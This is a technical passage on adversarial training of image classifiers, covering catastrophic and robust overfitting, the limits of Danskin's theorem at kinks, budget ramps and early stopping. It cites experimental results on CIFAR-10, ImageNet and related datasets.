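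Instability depends heavily on β and batch size. Li and colleagues trained ten networks per setting and counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. With β = 1, every run was unstable. With β = 3, all ten runs were unstable for batches of 128 images, seven for 256 and none for 512. With β = 6, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for their main result, one run was unstable for batches of 128 and none for larger batches. The original TRADES network seems unaffected, since RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack, about 3.5 points below the 56.6% that its designers measured with PGD.

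### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking is most abrupt in networks trained against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues had found that such training gave no robustness to PGD at large budgets. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got it to work by starting FGSM from a random point in the allowed set. But when they started from the image itself or made the step too large, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to 0%, even on the training images. Some learning-rate schedules and longer training made this more likely. They named the collapse catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy declines gradually while training accuracy still rises. To guard against the collapse, they ran PGD on a small batch of training images from time to time and stopped training when accuracy on it dropped.

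A collapsed network scores well on the measure used in its training. Li and Yu trained one that classified 88.6% of clean images correctly and 78.4% under FGSM, but none under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

The cause is a failure of the linear approximation behind FGSM. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. It is 1 on a perfectly linear landscape. During FGSM training it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, as the collapse occurred. The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer, so depth is not necessary. Setting one of that network's filters to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Li and Yu found a matching jump in the error of the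 linear approximation under FGSM training. The error stayed negligible throughout TRADES training with a multi-step attack.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the curved landscape by training a network at 8/255 until it collapsed, then attacking it with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. This means there was a ridge of high loss between the original image and the point where the training attack landed, as in the quadratic example above. Training then lowers the loss at those two points but uses no examples from the ridge between them.

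Pan saved the weights every 25 to 100 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Over an interval of 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. Three-step PGD also failed to reveal the collapse, and robust accuracy measured with it rose to 86%.

Pan's experiments also suggest why training does not restore the lost robustness. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The FGSM training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along this line, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness to PGD. The training loss therefore has almost no slope towards the robust weights. Pan measured this on one small architecture, and the accompanying propositions about the dynamics are informal.

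Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit to a smaller change to the input. When FGSM takes a step of ε from a uniformly random start and the result is clipped to the budget, on average half the input values change by less than ε, which makes the overall change about 18% shorter in straight-line distance. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit to the network's ability to recover from a collapse. In its experiment, training used no random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while ordinary FGSM training with a random start failed after about 15,000 batches.

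The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that a random start prevents the collapse. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Other accounts describe what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training attack to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network learns to associate with an answer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network had almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with a failure of linearity, which describes the loss surface rather than the features that produce it.

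### Remedies for one-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It works but needs extra gradient calculations, and several later methods aim for the same effect with less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) first aligned scores instead of gradients, which halved the training time, and then found that adding noise to the image was enough without any alignment term. Based on its tests, the paper attributes the benefit to improved local linearity. Jia and colleagues start each attack from earlier perturbations, so a single step produces a stronger attack.

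SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step length. If the slope along the attack direction falls to a fraction v of its initial value over a step of length α, a quadratic loss peaks at a distance α/(1 − v) from the starting point. Training already computes the gradients at both ends of the step, so estimating v adds almost no computation. SORA smooths the estimate, applies it to the next batch, and draws the step for each input value at random below the resulting limit.

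The results of Teymourian and colleagues suggest that the length of the steps matters more than their variety, which the paper emphasises. On PathMNIST, a dataset of pathology images, removing the random draw lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive length lowered it to 17.23%. Older remedies tuned on CIFAR-10 did poorly on PathMNIST. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and doesn't clip the result, scored 1.90% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA.

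Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan's one-step method collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs without this rule, while four runs with it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset's timing matters, since one run with a ten-point threshold reset an epoch later and ended at 7.94%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts there too. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are weak evidence of safety, since the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

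### Flattening the input landscape directly

If local linearity is what matters, training can penalise its absence. Let γ be the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. Then

max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ.

Robustness follows if the clean loss, the slope and the linearity error γ are all small. A small γ alone is not enough, because a loss that is perfectly linear but steep is still easy to attack. Computing γ is also an inner maximisation, so penalising it still requires a search for the worst perturbation.

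Curvature regularisation avoids the search by penalising the difference between the gradients at two nearby points, which is roughly the Hessian multiplied by the displacement between them. Local linearisation penalises the linearity error. RobustBench lists *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) at 38.50% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18, and *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) at 52.84% with a much larger WideResNet-40-8. The second figure is close to that of the original TRADES network, but the architectures differ too much to rank the methods by these figures.

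Li and Yu compared methods on a PreActResNet-18. Their one-step method adds the linearity error to the loss, and its better version also stops the training loss from going to zero. The better version reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack after about 45 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training reached 43.4% in 9 hours, and TRADES reached 46.4% in 22 hours. These multi-step baselines are low, however. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, obtained 48.33% with ten-step PGD training and 50.16% with TRADES on a similar ResNet-18, using the checkpoint that did best on held-out images.

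You and Lee derive a different loss from the curvature of cross-entropy as a function of the scores. Let Δ be the change in the scores that an attack causes, p the clean class probabilities, and e_y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is p − e_y, and its curvature never exceeds ½ in any direction. Taylor's theorem then gives

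L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ L(θ, x, y) + Δᵀ(p − e_y) + ¼‖Δ‖².

Suppose there are two classes, the first of which is correct, and an attack changes their scores from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The clean loss is 0.127, the middle term is 0.238 and the last term is 0.5, so the bound is 0.865, compared with an actual loss under attack of 0.693. Minimising the bound encourages correct answers on clean inputs and penalises large shifts in the scores, especially towards wrong classes.

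Using the bound throughout training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign. You and Lee computed the largest curvature of the input landscape at 1,000 test images, and the average was generally smaller for networks trained with the bound. But the inequality holds for a particular δ and does not cover a worse change that the attack missed. When the bound was added to the random-start FGSM of Wong and colleagues, accuracy fell from 43.34% to 38.48%. The bound also raised accuracy for PGD training, from 48.33% to 49.91%, so the gap between single-step and multi-step training remained.

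The controlled runs of Pan and Yao give a better idea of how close cheaper training can come. These are their results for CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
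| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 min |
| ELLE (penalises local nonlinearity) | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 min |

Pan and Yao write that good one-step methods match or surpass PGD training. They used weight averaging for the one-step methods, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where PGD training also uses it and leads LIET by half a point and GradAlign by 2.5 points. ELLE's spread is consistent with two successful runs near 47% and one collapse to about 3%, so its average describes neither outcome. Success on CIFAR-10 does not always carry over to CIFAR-100. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked scores across a whole batch, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with weight averaging reached 26.90%.

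## The outer minimisation: gradients and kinks in the robust loss

Once the attack has altered a batch of images, SGD has to change the weights to reduce the robust loss. A deep network's robust loss has no formula to differentiate, so training holds the altered images fixed and computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on them with respect to the weights. This shortcut does not account for how the worst change to each image shifts as the weights move. A theorem from the 1960s gives conditions under which the shortcut is exact, but adversarial training meets them only in part.

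### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, write g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) for the loss after a change δ, and φ(θ) = max_(δ∈S) g(θ, δ) for the robust loss. J. M. Danskin studied maxima of this kind in work on allocating weapons. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, Danskin's theorem has three conditions:

- The set S of allowed changes is nonempty and compact, which for budgets like those above means closed and bounded.
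- For every δ in S, g is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇_θ g is continuous in θ and δ jointly.

The robust loss then has a slope in every direction h, given by

φ′(θ; h) = max_(δ∈S*(θ)) hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ),

where S*(θ) is the set of changes that attain the maximum. If a single change δ* attains it, φ is differentiable at θ and ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). This is the gradient that training computes. The movement of the attack drops out because, at a maximum, a slight shift of δ within the allowed set brings no first-order gain in loss.

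We can check this on the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), because its robust loss has a formula. With ε = 0.1, the attack moved the input from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3). Differentiating the formula log(1 + exp(−(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖₁))) with respect to w gives −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3), or about (−0.151, −0.113). Holding the input at (0.4, 0.3) and differentiating the ordinary loss gives the same vector. The two can differ only if some weight is zero. Changing the corresponding input coordinate then has no effect on the loss, so the worst change is no longer unique.

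### When several changes tie for the worst

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem. They stated that, for any worst change δ, a step against ∇_θ g(θ, δ) lowers the robust loss as long as this gradient is not zero. Their proof sets h equal to the gradient, so the formula gives φ′(θ; h) ≥ hᵀh > 0. The robust loss therefore rises along h, and they inferred that it falls along −h. This is valid for a differentiable function, but at a kink a function can rise along both h and −h.

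Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found the error and gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, presents a version with one weight in his lecture slides. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the robust loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ attains the maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a gradient descent step with any learning rate makes θ negative and increases the robust loss.

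In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no direction could lower the loss. With two weights, the shortcut can fail even where improvement is possible. Suppose two changes tie for the worst, with loss gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient, with step size η, lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by η, so the robust loss rises by η. A step of length η in the direction (0, −1) would lower both losses by η.

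Latorre and colleagues propose a correction, Danskin's descent direction (DDi), that finds such a step. It collects several adversarial examples for the current weights and computes a weight gradient for each. It then looks for the best combination of these gradients, with nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes. The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest such combination. In the two-weight example, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1).

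How much this matters in practice depends on how often ties occur. Exact ties are rare, because the robust loss is differentiable at almost every setting of the weights. But training takes steps of finite size, so a near-tie is enough. In the example, the step still raises the robust loss if the second change's loss starts less than η below the first's. Near-ties seem to be common, since the 100,000 restarts of PGD reached many distant points with almost the same loss, and Cevher's slides show the same pattern. But the shortcut does harm only when the weight gradients conflict, and they don't have to conflict just because the losses are similar.

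The convex case also suggests that the error need not prevent training from making progress. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of Danskin's theorem for functions that are convex in the quantity being minimised. For these functions, the gradient at any worst change is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the function and never rises above it. Unless the weights are already optimal, a small enough step against a subgradient brings them closer to the best weights, even if the step raises the loss. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the argument applies only by analogy and does not guarantee the same result.

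The experiments with DDi had mixed results. Latorre and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and training was more stable than with PGD. These gains came in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each layer's outputs using averages over the batch. PGD training still did better in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, the function max(0, z) that most image classifiers apply after each layer. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this. Their counterexample disproves the corollary, but DDi has not replaced PGD training in the networks people use. DDi also needs several attacks and several weight gradients per image, whereas PGD training needs one of each.

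### Inexact attacks and ReLU

Danskin's theorem assumes that the attack finds a true maximum, but PGD guarantees at best a local one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a single ReLU unit. The network outputs max(θx, 0), the only training example is x = 0 with target 0, and the loss is the squared output. The attacker may move x anywhere between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope in θ is 2. A gradient step using that input and a learning rate of 0.1 would reduce θ to 0.8 and the robust loss to 0.64. But the slope of the loss with respect to the input is zero at x = 0, so a gradient-based attack that starts there never moves. The slope in θ is also zero at that input, so training stops with the robust loss still at 1.

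Mądry and colleagues answer this objection by shrinking the set of allowed changes to a region S′ over which the local maximum is the true maximum. The theorem then applies to S′. When the maximum there is unique, the step lowers the worst loss within S′, but the loss may rise elsewhere in the original set, as it does in catastrophic overfitting.

Separately, the second and third conditions fail for ReLU because it has no derivative at z = 0. Mądry and colleagues argue that the problematic points have measure zero and that training will never land on one. This is reasonable for weights drawn at random, but the attack searches for peaks of the loss, and in a ReLU network a peak can lie exactly on a kink.

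Liang and colleagues state a general version of the theorem that allows kinks. It replaces the gradient with a set of slopes collected from nearby points, and the slopes of the robust loss are the weighted averages of those at the worst changes. The theorem requires some continuity conditions and that g be Clarke regular in the weights, which roughly means that its kinks bend upward, as in max(0, z). ReLU networks do not generally satisfy this. When a unit that raises the correct class's score switches on, the slope of the loss goes from zero to negative, so the kink bends downward.

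The main evidence for the shortcut is therefore that it works in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they lowered the learning rate. One would expect such drops if the weights had been bouncing across kinks, but they are also common in ordinary training.

### A kink with one weight

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) examines how the kinks affect training even when the attack is perfect. Its simplest case has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss g(x, θ) = log(1 + exp(θx)), the logistic loss for an input with a negative label. Without an attacker, the loss falls smoothly towards zero as θ becomes more negative.

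The attacker may move x anywhere from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If θ is positive, the largest x is the worst, and if θ is negative, the smallest is. The robust loss is therefore

log(1 + exp((1 + ε)θ)) for θ ≥ 0, and log(1 + exp((1 − ε)θ)) for θ < 0.

The slope of log(1 + exp(cθ)) at θ = 0 is c/2, so the robust loss has slope (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of zero and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right. The slope jumps by ε because the worst input switches from one end of its range to the other when θ changes sign.

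At ε = 0.6 the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent passes through the kink and continues to the left, but more slowly. At θ = −2 the robust loss is 0.371, compared with a clean loss of 0.127.

At ε = 1.2 the slopes are −0.1 to the left of θ = 0 and 1.1 to the right. The robust loss now rises in both directions, so the best weight is θ = 0. With that weight, the classifier gives each class a probability of ½ for every input, and its robust loss is log 2, or 0.693. Moving to θ = −2 would increase the robust loss to 0.913, because the attacker can push the input past zero to −0.2, where a negative weight predicts the wrong class.

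Gradient descent never settles at this minimum if the learning rate is constant. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ increases towards zero in steps of about 0.01, crosses it, and then drops by about 0.11. A lower learning rate makes these steps smaller but doesn't reduce the gradients.

Liu and colleagues prove that multi-class linear classifiers behave similarly. As the budget grows, the set of weights that classify an example correctly under every attack can only shrink, and beyond some budget the all-zero weights are optimal. This is easy to see once the attacker can move the input to zero, because a classifier with no constant terms then gives every class a score of zero. With K classes, the robust loss is therefore at least log K, which the all-zero weights achieve.

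### How far the gradient can jump

For nonlinear models, Liu and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is smooth and derive a bound on the gradient of the robust loss. They use two constants. L_θθ limits how fast the weight gradient changes as the weights move, and L_θx limits how fast it changes as the input moves, measured in the norm of the budget. For any two settings of the weights,

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx.

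To derive the bound, let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for θ₁ and θ₂. Moving the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ with the input held at x₁ changes the gradient by at most L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Switching the input from x₁ to x₂ then changes it by at most L_θx times the distance between them. That distance is at most 2ε because both inputs lie within ε of the original image.

As θ₁ approaches θ₂, the first term goes to zero but the second does not. The gradient may therefore jump by up to 2εL_θx between neighbouring weights, which Liu and colleagues call gradient scattering. The robust loss stays continuous, and it changes no faster with the weights than the ordinary loss can. In the one-weight example, the slope of the ordinary loss at θ = 0 is x/2, which changes with x at a rate of ½, so the jump of ε equals the bound of 2ε × ½. For most networks the jump may be smaller than the bound, since the worst input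 may move very little when the weights change. ReLU networks have kinks of their own, which add two constants to the bound but leave the term in ε unchanged.

When a smooth loss is bounded below, standard results show that SGD makes the gradient small if its steps are small enough. For the robust loss, Liu and colleagues can only show that gradients much larger than εL_θx become rare, so their theorem allows gradients that never vanish and whose size is proportional to the budget ε. The proof treats the average length of a batch's gradient as if it equalled the length of the full gradient, which is accurate only when the batches differ little. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient, so it doesn't prove that training must fail to converge, though the one-weight example shows that it can.

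Curvature also has sources other than kinks. For logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack, Liu and colleagues prove that, with the norm of the weights held fixed, curvature increases with ε in every direction. The attack lowers every margin, and the logistic loss has its highest curvature where the margin is zero. For example, lowering a margin from 2 to 1 raises the curvature of the loss from 0.105 to 0.197.

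### What happens in real networks

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with different budgets and compared the start of training, the end of training, and the solutions found.

Over the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, networks trained with larger budgets had smaller gradients, stayed closer to their initial weights and reduced their robust training error more slowly. Randomly initialised networks are close to constant classifiers. Their average loss over ten random initialisations was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 at 8/255, compared with log 10, or 2.3026, for assigning equal probability to all ten classes. This resembles the linear case, in which a large enough budget makes the constant classifier optimal, although the theorem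 does not cover deep networks.

In the worst case, a network stays at the constant classifier throughout training. A ReLU unit whose output is zero for every training image is "dead". An attacker cannot affect it while its output stays at zero, so adversarial training tends to favour such units. If all the units in a layer die, the layers after it receive no information about the image and the layers before it receive no gradient. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens in narrow networks with large budgets.

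At the end of training, the effect of the budget on the gradients reversed. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training, and it was larger for larger budgets. This agrees with the theory but does not show that kinks kept the gradients large. Liu and colleagues measured gradients on batches, and a batch gradient vanishes only if the network fits the images in the batch well or their gradients cancel. A network that fits its attacked training images less well would have larger batch gradients even on a smooth landscape.

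The solutions were also sharper. Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of the robust loss and found that they grew with ε on both datasets. Dividing by the typical size of the loss at random weights did not change this, because that size differs by less than 0.2% between the values of ε used on CIFAR-10. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of sharpness predicts robustness on new images.

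In a further test, Liu and colleagues linked the curvature to changes in the attack. They shifted the trained weights by equal amounts in two opposite directions, attacked the training images at both points, and compared the two perturbations of each image. Along a random direction, the perturbations were very similar and the robust error did not change. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the perturbations were much less similar and the robust error rose sharply. This is the best evidence that abrupt shifts in the attack contribute to the sharpness, though the causation could run partly the other way, because a weight shift that damages the network more would also be expected to change its worst-case inputs more.

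In ordinary training, two networks started from different random weights usually reach solutions joined by a curve along which the loss stays low. In their last comparison, Liu and colleagues looked for such curves by training the control points of a Bézier curve (a smooth curve shaped by a few intermediate points) to minimise the average robust loss along it. They easily found flat curves for ordinary training and for small budgets, but with larger budgets the loss rose along the curve. A flat path of another shape might still exist, but searching for one means solving the same difficult optimisation problem at every point of the curve.

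### Ramping up the budget

If large budgets cause trouble mainly at the start, training can begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues increased ε from zero, either linearly or along a cosine curve, and then held it at its target. On CIFAR-10, both schedules reached 8/255 halfway through the ramp period.

The table gives test accuracy under the strongest of five attacks, with clean accuracy in brackets. The attacks were two lengths of PGD, two versions of self-adjusting PGD, and Square Attack.

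| Network and budget | Constant ε | Cosine ramp | Linear ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | 80.42% (98.44%) | 83.22% (98.92%) | 82.95% (98.94%) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.35% (71.75%) | 41.12% (74.94%) | 41.61% (76.44%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.74% (81.38%) | 43.84% (81.57%) | 44.31% (81.45%) |

The linear ramp improved the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points and left its clean accuracy nearly unchanged. For VGG, an older convolutional design without residual blocks, the ramps mainly improved clean accuracy, by up to 4.7 points. VGG was slightly less robust with the cosine ramp than with a constant budget, although Liu and colleagues write that ramping was better in all cases. The difference was well within the variation between runs. On MNIST the strongest attack was Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and this suggests gradient masking.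 The constant-budget network's accuracy was 91.42% under the PGD attack used in training.

Liu and colleagues' largest improvement came from an ensemble. They reset the learning rate twice during training, saved the network at the end of each of the three periods, and averaged the three networks' outputs. With a constant budget, this raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 42.74% to 49.02%. Adding a ramp in each period raised it only slightly further, to 49.46% with the cosine schedule and 49.32% with the linear one. The ensemble takes no extra training time, but it must run three networks on every image.

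Ramping the budget helped most where training was close to failing. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the two narrowest LeNets did not converge with a constant budget but reached competitive accuracy with either ramp. Budget ramps also worked over a wider range of learning rates. When the learning rate was ramped up over the first ten epochs instead, results at the lowest rate tested were worse than with a budget ramp, and some runs at higher rates failed to converge. This suggests that the budget itself, and not just large early steps, makes the start of training difficult.

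### Later work on convergence

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* also found that gradients are larger and vary more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Most adversarial training uses SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one and converges at a rate that depends heavily on the variance of the gradients. The paper proposes an optimiser, ENGM, that regulates how much each image contributes to the batch gradient, and proves that its convergence rate does not depend on this variance. ENGM addresses the variation between images, which can slow training even where the robust loss has no kinks.

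A guarantee for the whole procedure also has to cover the attack. Some convergence proofs for very wide networks simply assume that the attack is optimal. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, instead analyse the PGD attack together with the training, for two-layer networks of any width and any initialisation. To do so, they change the attacker's objective. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) is almost flat when the margin m is large, so its gradient is small when the attack starts from a confidently classified input. Reflecting this loss about the origin gives −log(1 + e^m), which is steepest at large margins and still rises as the margin falls. With this objective, they prove that the attack converges and bound the number of training iterations needed. The bound requires linearly separable data, which rules out CIFAR-10.

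## The robust generalisation gap and robust overfitting

A network can reach a low robust loss on its training images and still be easy to attack on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives a typical example, a PreAct ResNet-18 after 200 epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the network classified 84% of the training images correctly but only 43% of the test images.

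### Four accuracies and the gap

Clean and robust accuracy each have one value on the training images and another on the test images. For this network the four numbers are roughly:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | at least 84% | about 85% |
| Robust accuracy | 84% | 43% |

The two clean figures are estimates. Clean training accuracy should be no lower than robust training accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unaltered. The clean test figure is based on *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which a similar network trained for 200 epochs classified 84.67% of unaltered test images correctly.

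The robust generalisation gap is the difference along the bottom row, 41 percentage points. The clean gap, along the top row, is at most about 15 points here. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a clean gap below 10 points for ordinary training.

A network that guesses at random has no gap, so a small gap does not by itself show that training succeeded. The network in the example was most robust on test images at epoch 103, when it classified about 60% of the attacked training images correctly. In comparable runs, robust test accuracy peaks at about 53%, which would make the gap about 7 points. By epoch 200, robust training accuracy had risen by about 24 points and robust test accuracy had fallen by about 10. Most of the gap at epoch 200 therefore comes from gains on the training images that did not extend to the test images. Robust overfitting refers only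 to the ten-point fall in robust test accuracy.

### Two things the gap is not

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones, and it can exist even with unlimited data. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and each input has two features. The first equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise, and the second always equals 0.1y. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. A classifier that uses the sign of the second feature is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack, because the attacker can flip that sign. A classifier that uses the sign of the first feature is right 90% of the time in both cases. However much training data is available, any classifier that beats 90% on clean inputs gets at most 45% under attack. Researchers call the first feature robust and the second non-robust.

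Robust overfitting can look like this trade-off, because clean test accuracy often improves slightly while robust test accuracy falls, but sometimes both get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with an ℓ2 budget. Between its best checkpoint and the end of training, its robust test error rose from 56.8% to 62.5% and its clean test error from 37.5% to 39.9%. Curing the overfitting also doesn't have to lower clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' training method raised the best AutoAttack accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 47.51% to 51.13%, while clean accuracy went from 81.61% to 81.86%. When they also strengthened the training attack, AutoAttack accuracy rose only to 51.49% and clean accuracy dropped to 78.71%, which looks more like a trade-off.

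Running PGD on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which occurs even under the attack used in training. Rice and colleagues saw both when they trained networks against FGSM with a random start. Robustness eventually collapsed with a step size of 10/255. It did not collapse at 7/255, but robust test error still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% by the end of training.

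### What longer training does

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least hold steady, as training continues. Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks to test whether this also holds for adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they continued training robust networks that another group had released. Most of the networks were PreAct ResNet-18s, but the ℓ∞ result for CIFAR-10 below comes from a WideResNet-28-10.

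The table gives robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The best value is the lowest at any checkpoint, and the final value is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and budget | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

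Robust error rose in every case. The size of the rise is least certain on ImageNet, because the standard deviation of the error there was almost nine points over the last five epochs.

On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell sharply when the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, but it soon began to climb and kept climbing for the rest of training. Rice and colleagues tried four more gradual schedules, including a linear and a cosine decrease. These smoothed the curves but did not remove the overfitting, and none matched the best checkpoint from the schedule with the sudden drop. A larger drop improved that checkpoint slightly. Its error was 46.0% when the rate fell to 0.006, 46.7% when it fell to 0.01, and 49.3% when it fell only to 0.05.

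Robust overfitting can also begin without a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, training started at a rate of 0.01, and robust test error began to rise before the rate changed. With the ℓ2 budget, it rose from the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already low enough for overfitting to begin.

### Early stopping and how well the findings have lasted

Early stopping keeps an earlier set of weights instead of the final one. Choosing the checkpoint by its test error would use the test set for model selection, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

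Rice and colleagues then used early stopping to re-examine the progress reported for newer algorithms. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%. When they reran its code, they got 44.1% at the best checkpoint but 50.6% when they let training converge, so the published result depended on stopping early. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3% on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods had come from comparing their best checkpoints with the final weights of PGD training.

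Other remedies did no better than early stopping. Penalties on large weights left a final robust error of at least 53.0% on a PreAct ResNet-18. Cutout, which masks part of each training image, gave 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 49.1%. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 40.2%. Widening the network also lowered robust error, but robust performance still worsened late in training at every width.

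Later experiments have confirmed the decline many times, and choosing the checkpoint on held-out images remains sound practice. The claim that early stopping matches newer algorithms was true of those available in early 2020 but no longer holds. Wang and colleagues compared later methods under AutoAttack, giving accuracy at the best and final checkpoints:

| Training method | PreAct ResNet-18, best / final | WideResNet-34-10, best / final |
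|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% / 42.31% | 51.94% / 45.87% |
| TRADES | 48.09% / 46.40% | 52.76% / 45.62% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 49.89% / 43.83% | 52.65% / 46.34% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.09% / 49.85% | 53.32% / 53.38% |
| ReBAT (Wang and colleagues) | 51.13% / 51.22% | 54.78% / 54.80% |

TRADES and early-stopped PGD training are still within a percentage point of each other. ReBAT beats early-stopped PGD training by about three points on both networks, and its final checkpoint is as good as its best. Data augmentation has also become more useful. Adding CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised ReBAT's best accuracy on the WideResNet to 55.75%, though it did not help the smaller network within 200 epochs.

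Rice and colleagues did not explain why longer training hurts. Several groups have since proposed causes.

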